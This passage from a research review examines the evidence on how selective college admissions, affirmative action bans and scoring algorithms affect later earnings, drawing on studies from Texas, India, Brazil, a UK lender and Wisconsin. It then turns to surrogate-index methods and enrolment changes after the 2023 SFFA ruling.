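All five rows describe the same 200 people. Averaging their ranks would show almost no gain, while averaging their earnings in dollars would show a large one. The example exaggerates the contrast, but top earnings among Ivy-Plus students are extremely high. According to the working paper, 1% of them earn more than $1.9 million at 33. Compared with similar students from leading public universities, they are 1.4 times as likely to have incomes between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, and nearly four times as likely to be in the top 0.01%.

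Chetty and colleagues cite Seth Zimmerman's 2019 study of elite colleges in Chile as consistent with their results. Zimmerman compared applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs for elite business-focused degrees. Admission raised the chance of an income in the top 0.1% by 51%, but only men from expensive private schools benefited. It did not measurably raise that chance for women or students from other schools, even those with similar test scores, so admitting more of them would not have diversified the country's top earners.

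### Students who lose a place

When a full college admits an extra student, someone else loses a place. Most studies of selective colleges estimate a single average effect, which cannot show whether the admitted student gains more than the displaced student loses. In *Winners and Losers?*, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2020) estimated the two effects separately for the Texas plan mentioned above, which from 1998 guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any public university in the state.

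The plan opened the University of Texas at Austin, the state's most selective public university, to top students from schools that had rarely sent anyone there. It also made admission harder for good students outside the top tenth at schools that had traditionally sent many. Texas had not systematically recorded class rank before the plan, so Black and colleagues trained a prediction model on later students and used it to estimate which earlier students would have been in the top tenth. They compared each group's change with that of students the plan was unlikely to affect.

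Students who gained access became more likely to enrol in college and to graduate within six years. In the 2020 paper, they also earned higher wages nine to eleven years after high school. The abstract of the published version of *Winners and Losers?* reports this group's gains in enrolment and graduation but does not mention a gain in earnings, so the wage result is best treated as tentative.

About two-thirds of the displaced students went to less selective four-year public universities in Texas, and the rest went to community colleges. They were no less likely to graduate and showed no loss of earnings. Black and colleagues were unsure why one group gained while the displaced students lost nothing. They suggest that the displaced students may have had more support from their families, or that the group that gained benefited mainly from going to college at all, rather than from going to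 a more selective one.

The second explanation fits a finding by Chetty and colleagues. When they compared students with the same offers from Texas public colleges, later outcomes hardly depended on which college they chose. Colleges in California and elsewhere did not show this pattern, and nobody has explained why Texas differs. If moving between Texas colleges makes little difference, displaced students would lose little, and only people who would otherwise have skipped college would gain much.

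The Texas results are weak evidence about the mismatch hypothesis. Students who gained access graduated from UT Austin at about the same rate as its average student, but they had higher test scores than the students who lost access, so their success does not show how students with much lower scores would do there.

Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan (2010) studied engineering colleges in India that reserved places for lower-caste applicants. According to Antman and colleagues' summary, admission through reserved places raised students' earnings, but the upper-caste students they displaced lost even more. The comparison is in money, not percentages, so the same percentage change would be a larger sum for a group with higher earnings. Still, the result is the opposite of the Texas one. The policy moved income towards the disadvantaged group but appears to have reduced total income.

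A policy can also affect students who keep their places. A selective Brazilian university reserved 45% of the places in each subject for Black and low-income students. Machado, Reyes and Riehl compared applicants close to the admission cut-offs and found that students who narrowly got in through the quotas later earned 14% more. But earnings fell by a similar proportion among students on the same courses who were admitted without the quotas, including some from minority groups.

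One possible explanation, from Kannan and colleagues' model, is that employers expect less of a college's graduates after it lowers a cut-off. Slower teaching or less useful contacts among classmates could have the same effect. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for models like Liu and colleagues', in which admitting one person does not change what a place is worth to another.

Chetty and colleagues simulated what would happen if Ivy-Plus colleges stopped favouring recruited athletes, children of alumni and applicants with high non-academic ratings, and gave those places to other applicants whose test scores were similar to the current class's. In a typical class of 1,650, about 145 more students would come from outside the richest 5% of families. The share of graduates reaching the top 1% would stay about the same, because none of the three preferences predicts higher earnings.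 Chetty and colleagues assumed that a college's effect on its students does not depend on who their classmates are, but the Brazilian evidence suggests that it can.

### Where the disagreements come from

| Study | Who is compared | Years since the decision | Earnings measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleemer, California | URM and other applicants, before and after the ban | 6–16 | Average wages | About 5% lower for URM applicants after the ban |
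| Antman and colleagues, four states | People who turned 17 before and after a ban, in states with and without one | 7–23 | Average log earnings of those in work | 8.1% lower for Hispanic women; no clear change for men |
| Chetty and colleagues, Ivy-Plus colleges | Waitlisted applicants, admitted or rejected | 15, mostly predicted from year 7 | Chance of top-1% earnings; average rank | Chance 50% higher than at a leading public university; little change in average |
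| Dale and Krueger, US colleges | Students with similar offers who chose different colleges | 19 | Average log earnings | Little or no effect |
| Black and colleagues, Texas | Students who gained or lost access to Austin, before and after the plan | 9–11 | Average log wages | Tentative gain for those who gained access; no loss for the others |
| Zimmerman, Chile | Applicants just above and below cut-offs | Mid-career | Chance of top-0.1% income | 51% higher, only for men from expensive private schools |
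| Bertrand and colleagues, India | Lower-caste and upper-caste applicants near cut-offs | About 10 | Average earnings | Lower-caste entrants gain; displaced students lose more |
| Machado and colleagues, Brazil | Quota applicants near cut-offs | Early career | Average earnings | 14% higher; similar loss for classmates outside the quotas |

**The outcome horizon** matters most for the Texas result. The displaced students were about 27 to 29 when their earnings were measured, nine to eleven years after high school, and some may have been in graduate school or just out of it. The Ivy-Plus results show that a gap can be close to zero at 25 and substantial at 33, so the Texas students could still have a loss that was not yet visible. A short horizon cannot explain why Dale and Krueger found so little effect, since their subjects were in their late thirties.

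Dale and Krueger's findings appear to conflict with those of Chetty and colleagues mostly because of the choice of outcome. That choice does not explain why Bleemer found a clear fall in average wages and the other studies did not.

The better explanation for the differing results is the marginal student, the person whose college depends on the decision, and in particular where that person would otherwise go. Dale and Krueger's subjects were choosing between offers they already had. In the waitlist study, applicants gained almost nothing from admission if their likely alternative was as good as an Ivy-Plus college, and those with weaker alternatives gained the most. California's ban moved some students from highly selective campuses to much less selective ones, and a few out of four-year universities. The Berkeley applicants near the guarantee threshold, who mostly had strong alternatives,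 showed no measurable gain from admission.

The same reasoning may explain why, as Black and colleagues report, a small group of Black students in Dale and Krueger's data seemed to benefit from more selective colleges, although the average student did not. It may also help explain the Indian result, if the displaced upper-caste students could not get into a comparable engineering course elsewhere.

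Findings differ on whether disadvantaged students gain more than others from the same college, and differences in the colleges they would otherwise attend do not settle the question. Bleemer concluded that URM students gained more than others from selective campuses. Chetty and colleagues found similar gains for rich and poor students once they held the alternative college constant. Zimmerman found that only already privileged men gained at the very top of the earnings distribution. All three could be right, because the studies cover different colleges and different parts of the earnings distribution, but a college could not safely assume that any one pattern applies to its own applicants.

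How the effects differ between men and women is also unresolved. If Antman and colleagues are right, most of the wage loss after California's ban should have fallen on Hispanic women. Bleemer's published estimates do not separate men and women, but the linked university and wage records could be used to do so. Separate estimates would also show whether Black men who lost places at selective campuses earned more or less as a result. Census data cannot show this because they do not record who applied.

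## Automated decisions whose later outcomes were recorded

Nearly all the earnings evidence so far concerns rules that people applied. Researchers have followed very few scoring systems for long enough to learn what happened to the people scored, and the two most informative cases are outside college admissions. In one, staff at a British lender made the decisions, and economists later tested an algorithm on the same applicants. In the other, a Wisconsin system scored schoolchildren's risk of dropping out.

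### Borrowers whose loan depended on the examiner

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a company that makes short-term loans. The average first loan was just under £300, and interest rates averaged about 600%. A loan examiner in a branch approved or rejected each applicant immediately, but could not change the amount, the interest rate or the repayment dates.

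The company assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation. Native-born applicants could get any examiner on duty, while immigrants got one of those who shared their background. Whether an applicant got a lenient or a strict examiner was therefore close to chance. Being assigned to the most lenient of the 254 examiners rather than the strictest raised the chance of taking out a loan by 36 percentage points, when the average chance was 66%.

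This lets researchers isolate marginal borrowers, the people who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. Suppose two examiners each see 1,000 similar applicants. The lenient one makes 700 loans, which earn the company £190,000, and the strict one makes 600, which earn £160,000. The extra 100 loans earned £30,000, or £300 per marginal borrower on average. The selective labels problem does not arise, because applicants whom both examiners reject add nothing to either total. The method assumes that the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one would, and that examiners affect profits only by deciding who gets a loan.

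A lender that wanted only profit would use the same expected-profit cutoff for every group. If marginal immigrant borrowers are more profitable than marginal native-born borrowers, the company is turning away immigrants who would be more profitable than some of the people it accepts. Comparing average borrowers understates the difference, because the gap in average profit between immigrant and native-born borrowers was £102, less than a fifth of the gap at the margin.

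### Two yardsticks for the same decisions

Dobbie and colleagues compared marginal borrowers on short-run default and long-run profit. Default was measured on the first loan. Profit was everything a customer paid the company minus everything the company paid out, over the first loan and any later ones. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Marginal borrowers compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in first-loan default (percentage points) |
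|---|---|---|
| Immigrant minus native-born | +£570 (230 to 910) | −2.5 (−25 to +20) |
| Older minus younger | +£348 (28 to 668) | −14.4 (−35 to +6) |
| Women minus men | −£10 (−262 to 241) | −8.3 (−32 to +15) |

The examiners were too strict with immigrants and older people when judged by long-run profit, but they showed no statistically significant bias against any group when judged by loan defaults.

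Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference to how the company paid its examiners. Examiners' bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. Staff turnover was 62% over six months, so the company would have struggled to reward examiners for profits that took a year or two to arrive. Those profits came largely from "top-ups", where customers in good standing borrow back up to the original amount. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

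In their model, an examiner approves an applicant from group g if:

$$E[\text{long-run profit}] \ \ge\ \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}$$

Here t is the examiner's cost of approving a loan, b is the bonus rate, and β_g is how strongly the short-run measure reflects long-run profit for group g. If β is 1 for native-born applicants and 0.5 for immigrants, an immigrant's loan must have twice the expected long-run profit to be approved, even if the examiner isn't prejudiced. In the data, immigrant and older applicants were more likely to default early at a given level of predicted long-run profit, perhaps because they had less cash to absorb an unexpected bill.

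The examiners' choices are also consistent with the bonus influencing them. The second most lenient fifth of examiners had a rejection rate 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth. This reduced the default rate by 2.3 points but also reduced profit by £29 per applicant, worse than rejecting people at random. Prejudice is a less plausible explanation because most immigrants had an examiner from their own background, but that does not rule it out.

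An auditor who checked this lender's decisions after three months would probably have cleared it, but one who checked the same decisions after two years would have found that it was turning away profitable immigrants. Both would have used the right method but looked at different outcomes, the first at defaults and the second at profit in pounds. The earlier audit could not have included most of the top-up income because it had yet to arrive.

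The short-run result is less certain than the long-run one. The default estimates are too imprecise to rule out large gaps, and the estimate for older borrowers points towards the same bias as the profit figures. The contrast between the two results is clearest for immigrants.

The same thing could happen in admissions. Suppose a college judges its admissions staff by first-year grades, and that students from poorer families have jobs that lower their first-year average by 0.4 points but do not affect their later careers. Two applicants are both likely to earn $80,000 at 33. One has an expected first-year average of 3.0 and the other, who will have a job, 2.6. With a cut-off of 2.8, the college admits only the first. An audit of grades would find no bias, because borderline students would average 2.8 whatever their background. But at 33, the borderline students from poorer families would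 be earning more than the others.

### An algorithm trained on the later outcome

Dobbie and colleagues then trained an algorithm to predict long-run profit. They estimate that the company would have earned £55 more per applicant, a rise of 21%, if the algorithm had chosen the borrowers. Immigrant and native-born borrowers with the same predicted profit turned out about equally profitable, so the algorithm showed no sign of the examiners' bias. Most of the gain did not depend on knowing an applicant's nationality, age or sex. With the same 8.5-point increase in rejections, the algorithm would have raised profit by £38 per applicant with that information and by £33 without it.

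Nobody used this algorithm on new applicants. The 21% figure assumes that its predictions are correct for people who never took out a loan, and nobody can check those predictions. The records behind the "long-run" results also cover a short period. They end in February 2015, when the company's first applicants in the study had been customers for less than three years and its last for about two months.

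A more serious limitation is that Dobbie and colleagues measured the lender's profit, which is u(x) in the one-step model, and not Δ(x), the change for the person selected. At 600% interest, a customer who keeps topping up a loan may be both the most profitable and the worst off. Measuring profit over a longer horizon corrected the bias test but did not measure the delayed impact on borrowers. Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether more lending would have helped the immigrants whom the examiners rejected.

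### Ten years of dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System was meant to help the pupils it scored. The state's education department ran it from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year it estimated the chance that a child aged about 10 to 14 would finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil and school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 pupils, with their later outcomes.

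| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | About 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | About 6% | 83% |
| High risk | About 11% | Under 70% |

The score correctly ranked a pupil who graduated against one who did not 80% of the time. This is good for a prediction made four years ahead, though most of the "high-risk" pupils still graduated.

We cannot tell from the system's accuracy whether its warnings helped. If schools had successfully helped every pupil it flagged, the high-risk group would have graduated at the same rate as everyone else, and the system would have looked inaccurate.

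Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils on either side of the line between two labels. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled a pupil high-risk if the total was still below 0.785. Pupils with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 were nearly identical but got different labels. Among 1,888 pupils very close to the line, those labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled moderate-risk (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

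An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the study would have needed roughly four times as many pupils near the line to detect it reliably. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far below the line, who were most at risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in the other outcomes it measured.

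The estimate is hard to interpret because a label's effect depends on how schools respond to it. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it, and about a third of districts did not log in to see the scores in a typical year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. The uncertain result could mean that flagged pupils got no extra help, or that they got help that did not work.

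The scores also differed by race. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. Both scores were low enough for the high-risk label, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

They also question whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk of not graduating. In the first group 61% graduated, and in the second 68%. If help raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach would be easier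 to act on, and five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

That argument depends on how help affects different pupils. Suppose it makes no difference to pupils who would graduate anyway and enables one in eight of the others to graduate. For every 1,000 pupils helped, the individual list would then produce about 49 extra graduates and the school list 40. The school list also misses struggling pupils in good schools. Without records of the help pupils received, nobody can say which assumption is closer to the truth.

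The Wisconsin study tracked outcomes for about four years. Its first eighth-graders will turn 33 in about 2033, and researchers can't study whether a warning at 14 affected their earnings until then.

### Replaying admissions with grades, and with earnings

For college admissions, the nearest equivalent is a study that applies an algorithm to past student records. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) used data on US college students to examine whether an admissions algorithm should know applicants' race. The data were nationally representative and the outcome was college grades, according to an extract in Phenomenal World's *VISIBLE CONSTRAINT*. They found that including race could raise both the admitted class's predicted grades and its share of Black students.

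They argue that a college should first predict as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then apply any preference for fairness when it chooses whom to admit, for example by setting different thresholds. An invented example shows how hiding race can harm the group it is meant to protect. Suppose that test scores barely predict how group A's students will do in college and school grades predict it well, while in the much larger group B both matter equally. A single formula for everyone will mostly reflect group B.

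| Applicant from group A | Test score (0–10) | School grades (0–10) | Predicted college average, single formula | Predicted college average, group included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Second | 3 | 7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

If the college has one place for group A and uses the single formula, it admits the first applicant, who will probably struggle. With the more accurate formula, it admits the second, and the class is just as diverse but has better grades. The college could use that improvement to admit more of group A without lowering the class average. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, US colleges can no longer openly follow this advice on race.

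The replay shows whom an algorithm would have chosen, but it changed nobody's education. The grades come from whatever college each student attended, and people who never went to college have no grades.

Replacing grades with earnings would remove that last gap but create other difficulties. One is that pay reflects how employers treat people. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) lists how discrimination shows up in data as one of the main questions about fair algorithms. If employers pay group A 10% less for the same work, an accurate model will predict $80,000 for one applicant and $72,000 for an equally able applicant from group A. A cut-off of $75,000 would reject only the second. Lowering group A's cut-off by 10% would solve this, as Kleinberg and colleagues' approach suggests. But if the pay penalty is 20% in finance and zero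 in medicine, the model will also rank group A's future bankers too low compared with its future doctors, which no single cut-off for the group can correct.

Predicted earnings also don't measure how much admission would raise an applicant's earnings. One applicant might earn $150,000 at 33 if admitted and $148,000 if rejected, while another might earn $90,000 if admitted and $75,000 if rejected. An algorithm that ranks people by predicted earnings would choose the first applicant, who would gain $2,000 from admission, over the second, who would gain $15,000.

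The training data would be old, too. Wisconsin trained its 2020–21 model on data from children who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. A college that wanted to predict earnings at 33 for its 2026 entrants would have to train its model on data from people who entered in 2011 or earlier.

### Admissions software in 2025 and 2026

Colleges have begun using AI in admissions, mainly to speed up reading. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions offices across the US that use it on essays and transcripts. At Caltech, a tool called VIVA helped screen about 10% of recent early applicants, according to an article on the digital newsstand Magzter. Fortune (2025) reports that colleges stress that the software does not make the decisions, but that some have quietly introduced AI into their evaluations.

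Virginia Tech (2025) reports that two people used to score each application essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Since the 2025–26 cycle, one person and one language model have scored each essay, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points. The university says it uses the model to confirm the human score, so the obvious measure of success is agreement with a human reader rather than the student's later outcomes.

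In October 2025, the heads of the House and Senate Judiciary committees asked the College Board about undisclosed algorithms in admissions and financial aid. *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (MLex, 2025) quotes their concern that colleges may be using such software to maximise profits. In September 2026, the House education committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, about AI in admissions and in colleges' own scholarship awards, according to *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026).

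No known study measures later earnings under an admissions or scholarship algorithm. It is far too early for one at Virginia Tech, where 18-year-olds who applied in the first AI-assisted cycle will turn 33 in about 2041. Whether such a study is possible by then depends on what data colleges save now.

Any admissions study needs linked application and earnings records. A college would also have to keep the human score, the AI score and the final decision for every applicant. It would need a copy of the model that produced the AI score too, since software changes from year to year. Wisconsin's experience suggests also recording later events such as financial aid, tutoring and changes in course of study.

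The college should also record who read each essay. If it assigns readers by rotation, a researcher could compare applicants given generous readers with those given harsh ones, as Dobbie and colleagues did with loan examiners. But the essay is only part of an application, so suppose a generous reader raises the chance of admission by 2 percentage points, and admission raises earnings by 5%. Average earnings would then differ by only 0.1%. By the earlier formula, detecting that difference would take about 7.7 million people in each group, while Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. The lottery described earlier would need far fewer people, because it decides admission itself rather than one score.

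## Estimating long-run gaps before the earnings arrive

Economists can shorten the fifteen-year wait for earnings at 33 by predicting them from students' outcomes so far. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) worked out when such predictions are correct. A surrogate is a short-run outcome used in place of a later one. For example, cancer researchers may judge a drug by tumour size before they know how long patients will live. A surrogate index combines several short-run outcomes, such as graduation and early pay, into one prediction. The Ivy-Plus study similarly predicted top earnings from people's employers at 25.

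### The procedure and its three assumptions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how admission affects earnings at 33, but the applicants are only 25. She first takes an older cohort that has already reached 33 and measures how graduation and pay at 25 predicted its earnings at 33. She then uses that relationship to predict earnings for each younger applicant. Finally, she compares the average prediction for admitted applicants with the average for rejected ones:

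$$\mu(s,x) = E\,[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{older cohort}\,]$$

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{admitted}} \mu(S_i,X_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{rejected}} \mu(S_i,X_i)$$

Y is the long-run outcome, S the short-run outcomes and X the applicant's background, such as test scores. The first line is the index, and the second is the estimated effect, with n₁ admitted and n₀ rejected applicants. If admission was not random, the researcher must also adjust the averages for differences in background. She does not need to know which members of the older cohort were admitted.

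In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose that in the older cohort, a degree was associated with $15,000 more in annual pay at 33, and each extra $1,000 of annual pay at 25 was associated with $800 more at 33. If admission raises the graduation rate by 4 percentage points and average pay at 25 by $500, the estimated effect on pay at 33 is 0.04 × $15,000 + 0.5 × $800, or $1,000 a year.

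This estimate is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that admitted and rejected applicants with the same recorded background would have had the same prospects if they had received the same admission decision. Surrogacy means that once the researcher knows someone's short-run outcomes and background, learning whether they were admitted would not improve the prediction of their earnings. Surrogacy fails if admission also raises pay through contacts that the data do not record. It can also fail if something unrecorded, such as motivation, makes people both more likely to graduate and better paid. Comparability means that short-run outcomes predict earnings in the new cohort just as they did in the old one.

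Athey and colleagues proved that the two datasets alone cannot show whether the assumptions hold. A researcher can test surrogacy and comparability only where the long-run outcomes are already available.

### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues ran such a test on GAIN, a California job-assistance programme for people on welfare. In the late 1980s, evaluators in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

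The researchers then set aside Riverside's later results and tried to recover that figure from the early ones. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other GAIN sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each of the first few quarters.

| Method | Estimated effect on employment over nine years (points) | Standard error |
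|---|---|---|
| Actual result after 36 quarters | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters, assumed to last | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Index based on one quarter | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Index based on three quarters | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Index based on six quarters | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The programme's effect faded, so a forecast that assumed the early gains would last would have been nearly twice the true effect. The six-quarter index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, although the figures in the table imply a reduction of about half. The index is more precise because it leaves out the later chance variation in actual outcomes. However, the one-quarter index has the smallest standard error in the table and is the furthest below the true effect, so a small standard error does not mean that an index is accurate.

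After controlling for six quarters of surrogates, the programme had almost no remaining link to long-run employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside worked about 1 percentage point less than similar people elsewhere. Such an error does little harm if it is the same for everyone, because it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. Surrogacy matters a great deal here because, without it, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points.

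The test was also easier than predicting earnings from college records. It used the first six quarters of an outcome to predict the nine-year average of the same outcome, and those quarters made up a sixth of the period averaged. Using a degree at 22 to predict pay at 33 means predicting one kind of outcome from another.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine long-running randomised trials in developing-country economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method they used. Its standard errors averaged 52% of those from the actual long-run results, a reduction that would otherwise require a sample nearly four times as large. Bernard and colleagues think that missing surrogates and flaws in the prediction model caused the bias.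 The bias seemed smaller for simpler programmes, but better predictions in the older data did not reduce it. They found inconclusive evidence on whether a longer wait between surrogate and outcome makes it worse.

An error of 0.05 standard deviations could hide most of the effect of an admissions policy. With the standard deviation of 0.7 log points from the earlier power calculation, the error is about 3.5%, so a true gain of 5% would appear as 1.5%. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That advice is less helpful when a policy may have lowered earnings, because Bernard says it is unclear whether the bias is always downwards or towards zero. A true loss of 5% would appear as a loss of 8.5% if the bias is downwards and 1.5% if it is towards zero.

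### How a pooled index hides a widening gap

An index that pools groups can be right on average but wrong for each group. Suppose a policy raises the graduation rate by 10 percentage points in both group A, which makes up 20% of students, and group B, which makes up the rest. A degree adds $12,000 a year to earnings in group A and $20,000 in group B. If the groups had equal graduation rates in the older cohort, the pooled index values a degree at the weighted average of $18,400, which is too high for group A and too low for group B.

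| Gain per head | Pooled index | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $1,840 | $1,200 |
| Group B | $1,840 | $2,000 |
| All students | $1,840 | $1,840 |
| Change in the gap between groups | $0 | +$800 |

The policy widens the earnings gap by $800, but the index shows no change. A check like the one in Riverside would not reveal the problem, because the prediction for all students together is exactly right.

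The index has to let the value of a degree differ between groups. Adding group membership as another background characteristic does not do this, because it raises or lowers the index by the same amount for everyone in a group, and that amount cancels out when the researcher compares treated and untreated members of the group. The general formula allows the value of a degree to differ between groups, but the simple weighted sum that Athey and colleagues used for GAIN does not.

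The obvious solution is to estimate a separate index for each group, but this makes the estimates less precise. Suppose each cohort has 10,000 people, about half of whom graduate, the policy applies to half of each group in the new cohort, and earnings have a standard deviation of $40,000 among people with the same education. The pooled estimate of $1,840 then has a standard error of about $200. The estimate for group A relies on only 2,000 older people, and the $800 change in the gap has a standard error of about $400, with a 95% confidence interval from about $10 to $1,590. A study may therefore estimate the average effect precisely but barely detect the change in the gap.

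Separate indexes also reflect past conditions. If a degree was worth less to group A because employers discriminated, the index predicts earnings as if they still do so to the same extent. An admissions policy can itself change what a degree is worth. In Kannan and colleagues' model, for example, a higher cut-off for a group makes its degrees worth more than the older cohort's records suggest.

### When a college works through other routes

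Separate indexes cannot correct for effects that none of the surrogates capture. Suppose 95% of a group's students graduate from a selective college, and 93% of similar students graduate from the less selective one they would otherwise attend. If a degree raises earnings by $18,400 a year, an index based on graduation estimates the benefit of the selective college at $368 a year. If the selective college's contacts and reputation also raise pay by $5,000 a year, the index misses more than 90% of the benefit. If those contacts help only group B, the index also misses a widening earnings gap between the groups.

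California's ban suggests that this is a real danger. Even if a degree raised earnings by 60%, an index based on graduation would have predicted only a 0.4% fall in URM applicants' wages from the 0.7-point drop in their degree completion. The measured fall was about 5%. Other trends may explain some of that fall, but probably not enough to make such an index accurate.

More surrogates would help, especially the subject studied, the first employer and early pay. Early pay needs to be combined with graduate school enrolment, or the index will treat future doctors as low earners. Motivation would still be hidden, and it can make a degree look more valuable than it is. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) use other recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden factor. On data from Job Corps, a US training programme, their method recovered the experimental results even where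 hidden factors biased the standard index.

### Enrolment after the 2023 ruling

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* is an obvious use for these methods, because it affected colleges across the country and nobody can observe its effect on mid-career earnings yet. The court held that the race-conscious admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unconstitutional. Colleges may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected her life, if it is tied to a personal quality or ability. Data on where students enrolled were the first results available.

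The most detailed study, *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), links 12.6 million College Board test-takers in the high school classes of 2021 to 2024 to their college enrolment records. Among underrepresented minority (URM) students with an SAT score of 1500 out of 1600 who went to college, the share entering an Ivy-Plus college fell from 25.6% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2024. The share entering other colleges that admit fewer than a quarter of applicants fell from 28.6% to 26.5%. Most of these students went to public universities instead. The shares changed little for students from other groups with the same scores. In total, about 2,800 fewer URM students and 2,150 more students from other groups entered these highly selective colleges.

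Bloem and colleagues also used difference-in-differences to compare colleges newly subject to a ban with colleges the ruling did not directly affect, mostly public ones in the nine states with earlier bans. Relative to these colleges, the URM share of entrants fell by 4.8 percentage points at Ivy-Plus colleges and 4.0 points at other highly selective ones. This comparison may exaggerate the difference because some students who missed out on those places enrolled at the comparison colleges. The falls were 3.6 and 3.3 points when measured against each group's own earlier trend.

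A botched redesign of the federal student aid form also disrupted enrolment in 2024. The redesign should have affected poorer students most, but the share of entrants from lower-income neighbourhoods held steady or rose slightly at highly selective colleges. The redesign is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in URM enrolment.

Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, used federal data for 2018–24 to compare more selective colleges with less selective ones, allowing for their different earlier trends. At highly selective private colleges, the Black share of first-year students fell by 1.8 percentage points, nearly a third of its earlier level, and the Hispanic share fell by 1.7 points. The share receiving Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students, fell by 1 point, which seems to conflict with the neighbourhood figures. The government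 widened Pell eligibility in 2024, which may explain the conflict. If this added more recipients at less selective colleges, the share at selective colleges would appear to fall by comparison.

VerBruggen (2026), in *The Students for Fair Admissions Fallout*, reads similar federal data differently, describing the average changes as modest and stressing how much colleges varied. The Black share fell from about 11% to 8% across the Ivy League but hardly changed at Yale, Princeton and Dartmouth. Harvard's expert had estimated during the case that its Black share would fall by more than half if it dropped racial preferences and changed nothing else. VerBruggen thinks colleges reporting little change deserve scrutiny, though he says stable numbers do not prove that they broke the law. Bloem and colleagues suggest that numbers can also stay stable because a college loses some URM students to the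 ruling but gains others whom more selective colleges have turned away.

| Study | Comparison | Main estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloem and colleagues | Newly banned colleges and those not directly affected | URM share down 4.8 points at Ivy-Plus colleges and 4.0 at other highly selective ones |
| Snider | More and less selective private colleges | Black share down 1.8 points, Hispanic share down 1.7 |
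| VerBruggen | Elite colleges with new and earlier bans | Black enrolment down about 15%, Hispanic down about 1% |

VerBruggen's 15% is statistically uncertain because only four elite colleges had earlier bans. All three studies depend on students reporting their race. In the federal data, the share who declined to report it rose by about 2 percentage points after the ruling. After California's ban, nearly all such students were white or Asian. If that is true again, leaving them out understates the growth in white and Asian enrolment.

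The falls have continued at most elite colleges that have published later figures. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 25 of 27 had a smaller Black share of first-year students in autumn 2025 than in autumn 2023. Harvard's share fell from 18% to 11.5% over those two years, according to AP's *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (2025). Colleges do not all count race the same way, so their own figures are better for tracking one college than for comparing several. For example, Northwestern's Black share in 2024 was about 13% in federal data and 15% by its own count.

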